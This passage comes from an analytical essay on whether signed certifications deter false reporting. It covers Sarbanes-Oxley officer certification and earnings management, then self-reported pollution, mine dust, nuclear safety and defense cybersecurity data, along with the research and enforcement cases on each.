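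Other researchers disagreed. Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found positive abnormal returns on average for companies whose officers certified, and inferred that the oath had made the accounts more credible. Hirtle found that shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order gained 0.3% to 0.6% on certification day.

The 12 banks that certified several days early accounted for most of this gain. Hirtle also found larger gains at banks that were harder for outsiders to assess, for instance because they made more risky loans. This suggests certification reassured investors most where they had the most doubts. But she found no sign that the hard-to-assess banks had certified earlier than the others, so being hard to assess doesn't fully explain why the early certifiers gained most.

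Griffin and Lont found that share prices moved unusually far, in either direction, when the order took effect, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first filed their certifications, compared with equivalent dates in earlier years. Griffin thought this was because investors were uncertain, and perhaps confused, about what certification would cost. If so, the oath made investors more nervous, at least at first.

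Critics of the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues raised three problems. Most companies that missed the deadline certified later, so they differed from those that met it mainly in when they filed. The study's measure of normal price movement included the days around the event, which could hide an unusual reaction. Some companies also announced their earnings on dates that the study treated as relevant to certification. These are good reasons to doubt that investors didn't react to certification at all, but they don't show that it made anyone report more honestly.

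### Why a share price can't measure honesty

A share price responds to the difference between what investors expected and what they learn. Suppose investors see a 5% chance that a company's accounts hide a problem worth 20% of its value. The shares should trade about 1% below those of a similar company whose accounts investors fully trust. If every dishonest officer would refuse to swear to the accounts, a signature removes the doubt and the price rises by about 1%. If only one dishonest officer in five would refuse, the price rises by about 0.2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. If they would all swear falsely, and investors know this, the price doesn't move.

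A small average share-price reaction to certification could mean that investors expected dishonest executives to sign anyway, that they thought very few executives were dishonest, or that they had already predicted who would certify and priced it in beforehand. In the last case, certification could have improved the accounts without moving the price on the day. Nor does a price rise prove that the accounts were accurate, because shares will also rise if investors believe a false oath.

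The banks' gains therefore show at most that investors found the certifications reassuring. Researchers have to examine the accounts to find out whether investors were right to be reassured.

### Changing the books and changing the business

Managers can dishonestly reach a profit target without inventing sales by changing estimates in the company's accounts, which is called accrual manipulation. Accounts include many estimates, called accruals, because companies record income when they earn it and costs when they incur them, whether or not cash has moved. For example, a company owed $100 million by its customers has to estimate how much they will never pay. If it lowers the estimate from 5% to 3%, its reported profit rises by $2 million, although nothing about the business has changed.

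Real manipulation changes the business itself. Managers might cancel $2 million of advertising in December, or offer customers a discount to buy now instead of in January. In a survey published in 2005 by the economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80% of executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

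Cutting advertising is legal, and an officer can truthfully certify accounts that report it accurately, but shareholders may still lose money. If certification led managers to change the business instead of the books, this displacement would make the accounts more accurate but leave some companies worse run.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for such a shift, and their study, published in final form in 2008, became the standard reference. They used 87,217 annual observations on 8,157 nonfinancial companies from 1987 to 2005. To estimate accrual manipulation, they fitted this equation for each industry in each year:

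TA/A = k₁(1/A) + k₂(ΔREV/A) + k₃(PPE/A) + ε

TA is total accruals (profit minus the cash from operations), A is the company's assets at the start of the year, ΔREV is the change in its revenue, and PPE is the value of its property, plant and equipment. ε is the part of the company's accruals that its growth and equipment don't explain. Suppose the equation predicts accruals of minus 3% of assets for a company with $500 million in assets, but its actual accruals are plus 1%. The unexplained part is 4% of assets, or $20 million of profit.

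Cohen and colleagues treated large unexplained accruals as a sign of manipulation. An honest company with an unusual business can have them too, so the measure is better for showing trends across thousands of companies than for identifying individual manipulators. They used a similar approach to estimate real manipulation from operating decisions.

Cohen and colleagues found that accrual manipulation, which distorts accounting estimates, rose from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, especially in the scandal years of 2000 and 2001, and then fell significantly. Real manipulation, which changes business decisions to alter reported profit, declined before the Act and rose after it. Companies that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts had an obvious motive to manipulate their results. After 2002, such companies used fewer unexplained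 accruals and more real manipulation than similar companies had before. Cohen and colleagues concluded that managers had switched to methods that cost shareholders more but are harder to detect.

### Does the switch hold up?

The evidence that companies switched from accrual to real manipulation now looks weaker than it did. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with different samples, models and definitions, and extended it past 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the fall in accrual manipulation and the rise in real manipulation depended on some of these choices. They also found that companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act. One might have expected it to strengthen if certification had been pushing managers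 from one method to the other.

In *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, Espahbodi, Espahbodi, John and colleagues (2021) followed companies from 1996 to 2018. After adjusting for other influences, they found that accrual and real manipulation both fell in the years up to 2006. Accrual manipulation later returned to its old level, while real manipulation stayed lower.

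Espahbodi and colleagues' finding on real manipulation contradicts the original study because they made five adjustments for things such as a company's size, profitability and future sales. When they removed these adjustments, their main measures of real manipulation rose after the Act, as in earlier research. The adjustments are reasonable because a fast-growing software company and an old manufacturer spend money differently even if neither is manipulating anything. But if a company manipulates its earnings every year, the adjustments may hide part of the manipulation by treating it as normal for that company.

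Accrual manipulation probably fell in the first few years, since that result appears whether or not firms are assumed to have switched to real manipulation. The switch itself is much less certain, and the improvement in the accounts may not have lasted.

A temporary fall in misreporting would be consistent with executives fearing the new law at first, then noticing that little happened to people who broke it. Espahbodi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Simi Kedia and others of companies copying one another's poor accounting practices. Executives had to certify their companies' accounts throughout, but the copying stopped from 2003 to 2005 and reappeared from 2006 to 2008, possibly because the "sting" of the Act had worn off.

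### Too many reforms at once

Even if accrual manipulation had fallen permanently, it would be hard to attribute the decline to certification. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, required companies to assess their internal controls every year, and lengthened prison terms for fraud generally. The scandals had made investors more suspicious and destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms.

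Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, gave three reasons why accrual manipulation probably became riskier: greater legal liability for executives, more independent auditors, and greater public awareness of aggressive accounting. Only the first concerns certification. Cohen and colleagues also left open whether the change was caused by the sanctions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or by the bad publicity and legal costs of the scandals.

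The June 2002 order covered only companies with revenues above $1.2 billion, so researchers could briefly compare companies with and without certification. But on August 29, about two weeks after the first deadline, the SEC extended certification to every listed company. That was too short a time for a difference to appear in annual accounts. Some companies also left the stock market after the Act, which changed the group of companies in the data.

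The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and SEC staff send a letter when they have questions. Companies that received a letter reduced accrual manipulation over the next two years but increased real manipulation, which means changing business decisions to alter reported earnings. Companies with and without letters were already certifying their accounts, so certification can't explain why those that received one changed more. The regulator's questions are a more likely reason.

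The other comparison comes from the United Kingdom, which began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the auditor's report by name. According to Espahbodi and colleagues, a 2020 study by Liu found no significant change in either kind of manipulation among companies that had just met an earnings target. The UK rule is closer to a test of the signature alone, since it didn't come with an overhaul of auditing. However, the signers were auditors, who don't write the accounts and may already have had strong reasons to protect their reputations.

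### How much fraud stays hidden

Earnings manipulation is often legal, so a fall in it is weak evidence about fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

After Enron collapsed, people had reason to suspect Andersen's former clients. New auditors took over their books, and journalists and investors betting on falling share prices looked for more fraud. Suppose this extra scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of Andersen's clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1% of other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most one fraud in three.

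Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that started before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies did not know the scrutiny was coming. Their best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny detects 33% of frauds, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

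In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing this by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are exposed, gives a total of a little over 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. About 41% of companies a year had accounting violations more serious than clerical errors, but many of these may have been inconsequential.

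The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that they were on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, and no significant difference between the two groups in frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If that scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, the true share of frauds that go undetected is higher than estimated. On the other hand, all the securities frauds are allegations that companies settled for at least $3 million, so no court had established intent to deceive.

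One estimate is that 8.2% of companies were committing securities fraud in 2002 and 2003. If the 947 companies under the SEC's order were typical, about 78 of them were committing fraud around the time their officers had to swear to the accounts. Only a handful of companies failed to certify, and most were already known to be in trouble. Many officers of fraudulent companies therefore probably swore that their accounts were accurate, although some may not have known about the fraud.

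The estimated rate of fraud fell from 14.6% in 2000 and 2001 to 7% in 2004 and early 2005, but this isn't good evidence that the Act worked. Dyck and colleagues applied the same detection rate to every period, and the detection rate may have changed after the scandals. Fraud also rises in booms, and their estimate for 1998 and 1999 was only 8.7%. They say they can't tell whether the Act reduced fraud.

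By one calculation, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cover its compliance costs if it cut the share of large companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%. Fraud cost shareholders about $254 billion a year at 2004 share prices, so that reduction would save about $25 billion a year, while companies were spending an estimated $19.9 billion a year to comply. The savings and compliance costs are for the whole Act, so they don't measure the value of certification alone.

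The earlier example, in which the signer stood to gain a $0.5 million bonus and valued a conviction at a loss of $30 million, assumed that the regulator detects one lie in ten. If the regulator detects one in three, even a signer who has cut q, the chance of proving knowledge, to one in twenty faces an expected loss about equal to the bonus.

But chief executives often hold shares and options, and may gain far more than that from false accounts. If the gain were $5 million, prosecutors would have to convict the signer in half of all detected cases to make the lie unprofitable. Cohen and colleagues found that accrual manipulation surged before the Act at the same time as stock and options became a larger share of executives' pay.

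### Few cases against the people who sign

Soon after the Act passed, prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, with false certification under section 906. Several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy of all charges. False certification was one of about three dozen charges, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, and the jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form.

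The whole case against Scrushy failed, so his acquittal doesn't show that false certification is especially hard to prove. Timothy Hoeffner, a securities lawyer, told The New York Sun that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, the next logical step would have been to find that he had also filed a false certification. Without proof that he knew, it seems neither charge could succeed, so his signed certification had not made a conviction easier.

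Seven years later, a law-firm commentary, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), drew on a Wall Street Journal report that prosecutors were not using the provision. The title is an overstatement, since prosecutors had charged Scrushy under it. The commentary attributed the lack of use partly to the government's growing doubts that, in complex financial cases, it could persuade juries that anyone had committed a crime. Prosecutors have since charged other people with false certification, but sometimes for much cruder conduct than a disputed accounting judgment. One indictment alleged that a company had filed a certification in the name of someone who had not signed it and was not acting as its chief financial officer.

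Civil cases should be easier than criminal ones, partly because the SEC's rule on section 302 covers officers who were merely negligent. But Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, reviewed five years of SEC cases and found that the SEC was reluctant to pursue false certifications unless there was also a fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, made the fullest study of these cases. They give the main figures in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog:

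| SEC enforcement | Number |
|---|---|
| All cases, fiscal year 2023 | 784 |
| All cases, fiscal year 2024 | 583 |
| Cases alleging a false certification by a chief executive or finance chief, 2020 to 2024 | Fewer than 24 |
| Cases based only on a knowingly false certification, since 2002 | Apparently 1 |
| Cases based only on a negligent certification, since 2002 | 0 |

The SEC brought fewer than five false-certification cases a year, under 1% of its total. Most of the accused officers worked for small companies, and cases against executives of the large companies in the S&P 500 index were "nearly nonexistent". If one in ten of the 2,757 large companies studied by Dyck and colleagues was committing fraud in a single year, that would be about 276 companies. The comparison is rough because the fraud estimate is about 20 years older than the enforcement figures, but the gap is very large.

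Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice and think accounts would become more accurate if the SEC enforced the rule evenly. They may be right, but there is a more innocent explanation for why the charge nearly always accompanies another one. Once the SEC can prove that an executive committed fraud, it gains little from also proving that the executive signed a form denying it. In that situation, rarely using the charge does little to weaken deterrence.

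That explanation doesn't cover negligence. An executive who signs without checking may have committed no fraud, so a civil case for careless certification might be the only way to punish him. Such cases would also give officers a reason to ask questions. The SEC has settled many claims of negligent certification alongside other charges, but it has never brought one by itself. The complaint described by Cooley accused a chief executive of certifying accounts he had not read, but even there the company had allegedly filed wildly inaccurate accounts with forged auditors' reports.

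## Pollution, safety and security reports compared with independent measurements

Smoke, coal dust and missing computer defenses are easier to measure than a company's true profit. An outsider with the right equipment can measure them where the firm did and compare the results with the report the firm signed. Researchers can only estimate how many executives certify false accounts, because no instrument can measure true profit.

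### Signed reports on water and air

An American factory or sewage plant with a federal permit to discharge wastewater takes its own samples and sends the results to the regulator in a discharge monitoring report. A senior official certifies "under penalty of law" that they believe the report is true, accurate and complete, based on asking the people who gathered the data. The official also acknowledges that a knowing violation can lead to a fine or imprisonment. Under the Clean Water Act, a first offense of knowingly filing a false report carries a maximum prison term of two years.

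This certification covers specific numbers and obliges the signer to ask about them. But agencies have raised concerns about fraud in self-reports and suggested that federal and state enforcement is unlikely to detect it, according to *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment of Self-Reported Wastewater Treatment Plant Discharge Data* (Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017).

Beiglou and colleagues examined three years of discharge data using Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large. The share beginning with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly, so the test can flag suspicious reports without water samples. But an honest plant with a steady process might also break the pattern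 by reporting 41, 43 and 44 month after month, so the test is better for choosing which plants to inspect than for proving that anyone lied.

Manufacturers also report their annual releases of certain toxic chemicals to a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported amounts also did not follow Benford's law.

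These mismatches are weaker evidence of lying than they seem. A monitor picks up chemicals from every nearby source. A factory may also estimate its releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation formula can lower the reported figure without anyone lying. The problem may also have eased. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that reports on lead had become more accurate, which they called a puzzle.

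### Cleaner air on the days that count

An accurate reading can still mislead if polluters know when the monitor will run. The EPA sets limits on fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed them face costly restrictions on new and existing factories. To save money, the agency lets many monitoring stations sample the air only one day in six, and it publishes the dates in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days near stations that sampled one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and more than 7% lower where the county's recent readings had come close to the limit. Zou found no gap around stations that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six station closed. The weather and the working week are therefore unlikely to explain it.

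A small gap can matter when pollution is near the legal limit. Suppose a county's air averages 15.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on unmonitored days and 1.6% less on monitored days. The station will record an average of about 14.96, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. An official could truthfully swear to every reading, because each one is correct.

Some of the cooperation may have come from local governments. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. Zou also found that people mostly cut pollution on monitored days without polluting more on other days to make up for it.

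States run the air pollution monitors, and the EPA generally lets each one miss up to a quarter of its required samples. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether monitors missed more samples on polluted days. A monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City normally captured 88% of its data, but that rate fell by 28 percentage points on days when the city had issued a pollution alert. They then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in at least 14 metropolitan areas.

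EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before periods of high pollution. The researchers were not convinced, because maintenance should leave a monitor ready to record the peak, and these monitors missed it. They proposed filling the gaps with estimates based on nearby monitors, so that counties would no longer benefit from missing readings.

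Automation closes some of these gaps but can also change where officials focus their efforts. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* finds that local governments in China responded to automated monitors by concentrating on the areas around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2%.

These studies cover government monitors, so they can't show how often company officers sign false reports. But a firm that knows when an inspector will come, or can choose which day to sample, has the same opportunity to produce a report that is truthful but unrepresentative.

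### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on false compliance reports. For two years, the team worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change how factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution.

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had needed an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report, and could close a polluting factory or cut off its water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected a utility at least once at about 10% of the factories.

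But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client, and one who never took the samples could charge less. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

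- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

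They also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the study's main estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Engineers' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

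The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

Temporary clean-ups can't explain most of the gap, though some factories may have cleaned up for the auditor, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the engineers' readings did. Real pollution varies much more than the auditors' readings did. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring.

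About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest factories had cut back most. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The legal penalties for auditors and factories were the same under both systems, but the experiment changed the auditors' independence, pay and chance of being caught. This is good evidence that false reporting can be widespread despite a heavy penalty, and that the same penalty starts to deter it when the regulator receives accurate information. Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Random checks alone might have reduced false reporting less, because a lenient auditor would still have attracted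 clients. The experiment also didn't test the effect of threatening prison or of having a factory's own manager sign.

### Coal dust and the white spots

American coal companies sample and report the dust that their own mines produce. Breathing this dust causes black lung, an incurable disease. A 1969 law limited miners' exposure and required operators to measure it. Miners objected that this was like having "the fox guard the chicken coop" (Weeks, 2003, *The fox guarding the chicken coop*).

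A miner wears a pump that draws air through a filter in a cassette. The mine operator mails the cassette, with a card describing the sample, to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which weighs the dust. Federal inspectors also take their own samples. *The accuracy of self‐reported regulatory data* (Boden and Gold, 1984) compared operators' and inspectors' samples for three mining jobs at 54 large underground mines from 1976 to 1978, and concluded that mine owners widely underreported dust. According to Michigan Public's *Black-Lung Rule Loopholes Leave Miners Vulnerable* (2012), an investigation by NPR and the Center for Public Integrity, inspectors found more dust than the companies did in 24 of 30 years.

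In February 1989 a technician at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) noticed a dust-sampling filter with a clean white circle in the middle. A colleague had produced similar circles in 1983 by blowing air backward through cassettes, which removes dust and reduces the sample's weight. MSHA began examining filters from every mine. By March 1990 it had found about 3,900 with white centers, or 6.5% of all samples, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Secretary of Labor v. Keystone Coal Mining Corp* (1998). It then announced that it would reject such samples, and the share with white centers fell below 1%.

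In 1991 MSHA issued about 4,700 citations, with proposed fines of about $6.5 million. It lost the test case, and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (1995) upheld the judge's ruling that a white center did not prove tampering with the filter. Dropping a cassette or stepping on its hose could also produce a white center. During the hearing, an expert for the companies twice dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a hose and produced one each time.

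The sudden fall in white centers in March 1990 suggests that people stopped tampering because they had been caught. But cassettes made before 1990 were more prone to white centers, so newer equipment could explain some of the fall. Many of the inspectors' own samples also had white centers, and these declined at about the same rate, although inspectors had no obvious reason to cheat. On the other hand, the government's expert calculated that the rate at Keystone's Urling No. 1, the mine in the test case, had fallen from 43% to 0.18%. Keystone's expert saw a gradual decline, and 33 employees of Keystone's parent company denied tampering or seeing anyone else do it.

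MSHA lost, even though civil cases have a lower standard of proof, because the judge read the rule as covering only deliberate alteration. The appeals court suggested that MSHA might have done better if it had first adopted a formal rule treating a white center as evidence of tampering unless the mine operator could explain it.

Prosecutors had more success when someone confessed. Judge Broderick's *Order of Dismissal* describes a mine that hired a contractor, Triangle Research, to take its samples and gave it signed blank forms. Two men from Triangle admitted falsifying samples and went to prison, and the mine and its principal agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the government. In another case, investigators matched blue fibers in a mine's samples to the carpet in the manager's office. NPR and the Center for Public Integrity found records of 103 cases that ended in convictions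 for fraudulent sampling from 1980 through 2002, or four to five a year. MSHA reported no closed cases in the following decade.

Mines could also keep their readings low legally. They could sample when production was half its average, and for only eight hours of a shift that often lasted ten. If an inspector found too much dust, the company could take five new samples and average them. From 2000 to 2011, about 53,000 valid samples exceeded the limit, but MSHA issued fewer than 2,400 violations. A company could therefore honestly report a sample over the limit and usually escape punishment, which makes the cheating harder to explain. Some miners told NPR they believed honest sampling would have shut down their mines.

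According to GAO's *Mine Safety and Health* (1993), MSHA had known since 1975 that it needed cassettes that were harder to tamper with, but it did not require them until 1992, after a manufacturer had developed one privately. In 2014, a federal dust rule set requirements for continuous personal monitors, let inspectors judge compliance from a single shift, and allowed MSHA to decertify people who took samples for mines.

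A continuous dust monitor can work accurately and still misstate miners' exposure if it is in the wrong place. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that in October 2020, inspectors at a Kentucky mine owned by Black Diamond Coal found the monitor a miner should have been wearing underground in a first aid trailer on the surface. The dust examiner went to prison for six months for falsifying samples and lying to investigators, and the company received two years' probation. The monitor's location alone was much stronger evidence of falsification than a white spot on a filter.

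Even recent cases have had mixed results. In 2018 prosecutors charged eight people connected with Armstrong Coal, with allegations that included false statements on dust certification cards (Louisville Public Media, 2018), and in 2019 they charged a ninth, the most senior official. Five took plea deals that avoided felony charges. Insurance Journal's *Jury Acquits 4 Coal Officials in Dust Collection Tampering Trial* (2021) reports that a jury acquitted the other four, including the senior managers, after defense lawyers argued that their clients had not rigged the dust-sampling pumps. One of the safety officials who pleaded guilty received six months' probation for removing sampling devices from miners too early, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

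### A hole in a reactor lid

A physical inspection of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio exposed false statements that had persuaded the regulator to wait. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran Davis-Besse, asked for more time and described its earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been. Boric acid deposits had hidden parts of the lid during those inspections. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002.

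The next month, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. Investigators could then compare the company's letters with the plant's records and videos of earlier inspections.

In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors deferred its prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A vice president had signed the letters, but prosecutors charged two engineers and a consultant who had helped prepare them. Juries convicted both engineers of some charges and acquitted the consultant. Neither engineer went to prison, although one spent time in home confinement.

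The convictions did not settle whether that engineer, David Geisen, knew the statements were false, because the judge had told the jury that it could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC had separately banned him from nuclear work on the ground that he actually knew, and its licensing board later lifted the ban because the agency's staff had not proved that he did. The jury and the board reached different results on the same letters partly because they applied different tests of knowledge. The willful blindness doctrine may have made Geisen's conviction possible, but someone else had signed the letters.

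### What Massey Energy told its shareholders

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Several workers later told investigators that they had been ordered to manipulate dust samples. Prosecutors charged the company's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with conspiring to break mine safety rules and with making false statements about safety after the explosion, as Massey's share price fell.

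The company had told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations and that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the charges over the statements, which carried far longer prison terms. He served a year in prison, the maximum for the misdemeanor.

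Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure why this jury split, but the two charges called for different evidence. For the conspiracy charge, prosecutors had violation reports that Blankenship had received and phone calls he had recorded himself. To prove that the statement was a lie, they had to show that Massey was not striving to comply, which is a claim about effort and intention. A company can break hundreds of rules and still say it tries not to. A statement that the mine had received no serious citations that month would have been much easier to check.

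### Defense contractors mark their own work

US defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 computer security requirements, such as using more than a password to control access. Since late 2020, most have needed a recent score on file, showing how well they meet these requirements, to win new contracts. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

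The Defense Department introduced the scores partly because contractors had been promising to comply and then not doing so. In 2019 its Inspector General tested the networks of a small group of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required protections. The group was too small to reliably estimate how common such failures were across the industry.

In January 2021 the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, which is 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313. MORSECORP did not correct its score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

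The first score may have been careless rather than dishonest, since small contractors often misunderstand the requirements. After the consultant's report, the company could no longer say it didn't know. The government pursued the case under the False Claims Act, a civil law that allows triple damages and also covers recklessness, so it did not have to prove a deliberate lie. Routine checking had not exposed the misreporting. The case began when the company's head of security sued under the Act, which gives insiders who report fraud a share of the money recovered.

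The department is now moving to outside certification. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, contractors at first mostly assessed themselves. In a second phase, set to begin on November 10, 2026, many contracts involving sensitive information require a certificate from an accredited assessor. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

The contractor still chooses and pays the assessor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Assessors must be accredited and follow rules against conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's auditors also needed a license and could lose it. The department could learn from the experiment by repeating a random sample of assessments itself and publishing how often its results differ from the assessors'.

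### The software form that became optional

The federal government tried a simpler attestation for its software suppliers. After hackers used a tampered software update to get into federal agencies in 2020, President Biden ordered stricter security for suppliers. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a form on which a supplier's chief executive, or an authorized designee, attests that the company follows certain secure development practices. These include separating the systems used to build software and checking the software for known weaknesses. The form warns that a willfully false statement may violate § 1001.

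A buyer can't see most of these practices by examining the finished product. A company could obtain an assessment from an approved outside body, but most could sign a statement instead. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the statements against supporting evidence. President Trump canceled that plan in June, before CISA could find out how many were true.

In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, which it criticized as burdensome and unproven. Agencies may still ask for the form if they think the risk justifies it. Nobody had proved that the requirement worked, and the checks that were canceled would have been the most direct way to find out.

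## Moving from civil fines to prosecution

When officials find a false certification, they usually respond with a warning letter or a civil fine, and prosecute only later, if at all. The threat of prison may still affect how firms respond to these milder measures, because a firm that ignores a warning might expect a harsher penalty.

### How a case escalates

Suppose a factory certifies every month that its wastewater is within the legal limit, but an inspector's sample is well over it. The agency typically begins by warning the factory in writing to fix the problem. If the factory doesn't, the agency can seek a civil penalty. Many firms settle at this point by signing a consent order, a binding agreement to pay and make specific changes. If officials suspect a crime, they can refer the case to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. Officials can also skip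 steps, for example if an employee reports that the factory is dumping waste at night.

The law does little to separate civil pollution cases from criminal ones. A civil case requires no proof of the defendant's state of mind, while most environmental felonies require that the defendant acted knowingly. But *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (Uhlmann, 2014) points out that polluters often do act knowingly. A company that never installed a required filter knows that it has none, yet the government usually treats this as a civil matter. Uhlmann, who used to run the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, considers lying the most important factor in turning a civil case into a criminal one.

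A signed statement makes a lie easier to prove. Suppose the factory's manager certified on January 15 that the wastewater was within the limit, and investigators find a laboratory report, emailed to the manager on January 9, that showed pollution at twice the limit. Without the certification, they could show a pollution violation but would still have to work out who was responsible. With it, they can show that a named person made a definite statement six days after receiving evidence against it.

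Prosecutors can sometimes charge a false record when they couldn't charge the conduct it hides. The United States generally has no jurisdiction over a foreign ship that dumps oily waste on the high seas. But a ship that enters an American port must have accurate waste records, so prosecutors charge the shipping company and its officers with presenting false ones. About a tenth of the 864 defendants in Uhlmann's study faced charges under the law on pollution from ships.

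The milder steps also help prosecutors, because a manager who has received a warning letter can hardly claim to have signed the next certification in ignorance. The signer who had arranged not to know expected to lose only $0.15 million by signing, against a $0.5 million bonus. Suppose a warning letter raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, because the inspector plans to return, and the chance of proving knowledge from 5% to 40%. The expected loss rises to $6 million, even though the maximum sentence hasn't changed.

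### The enforcement pyramid

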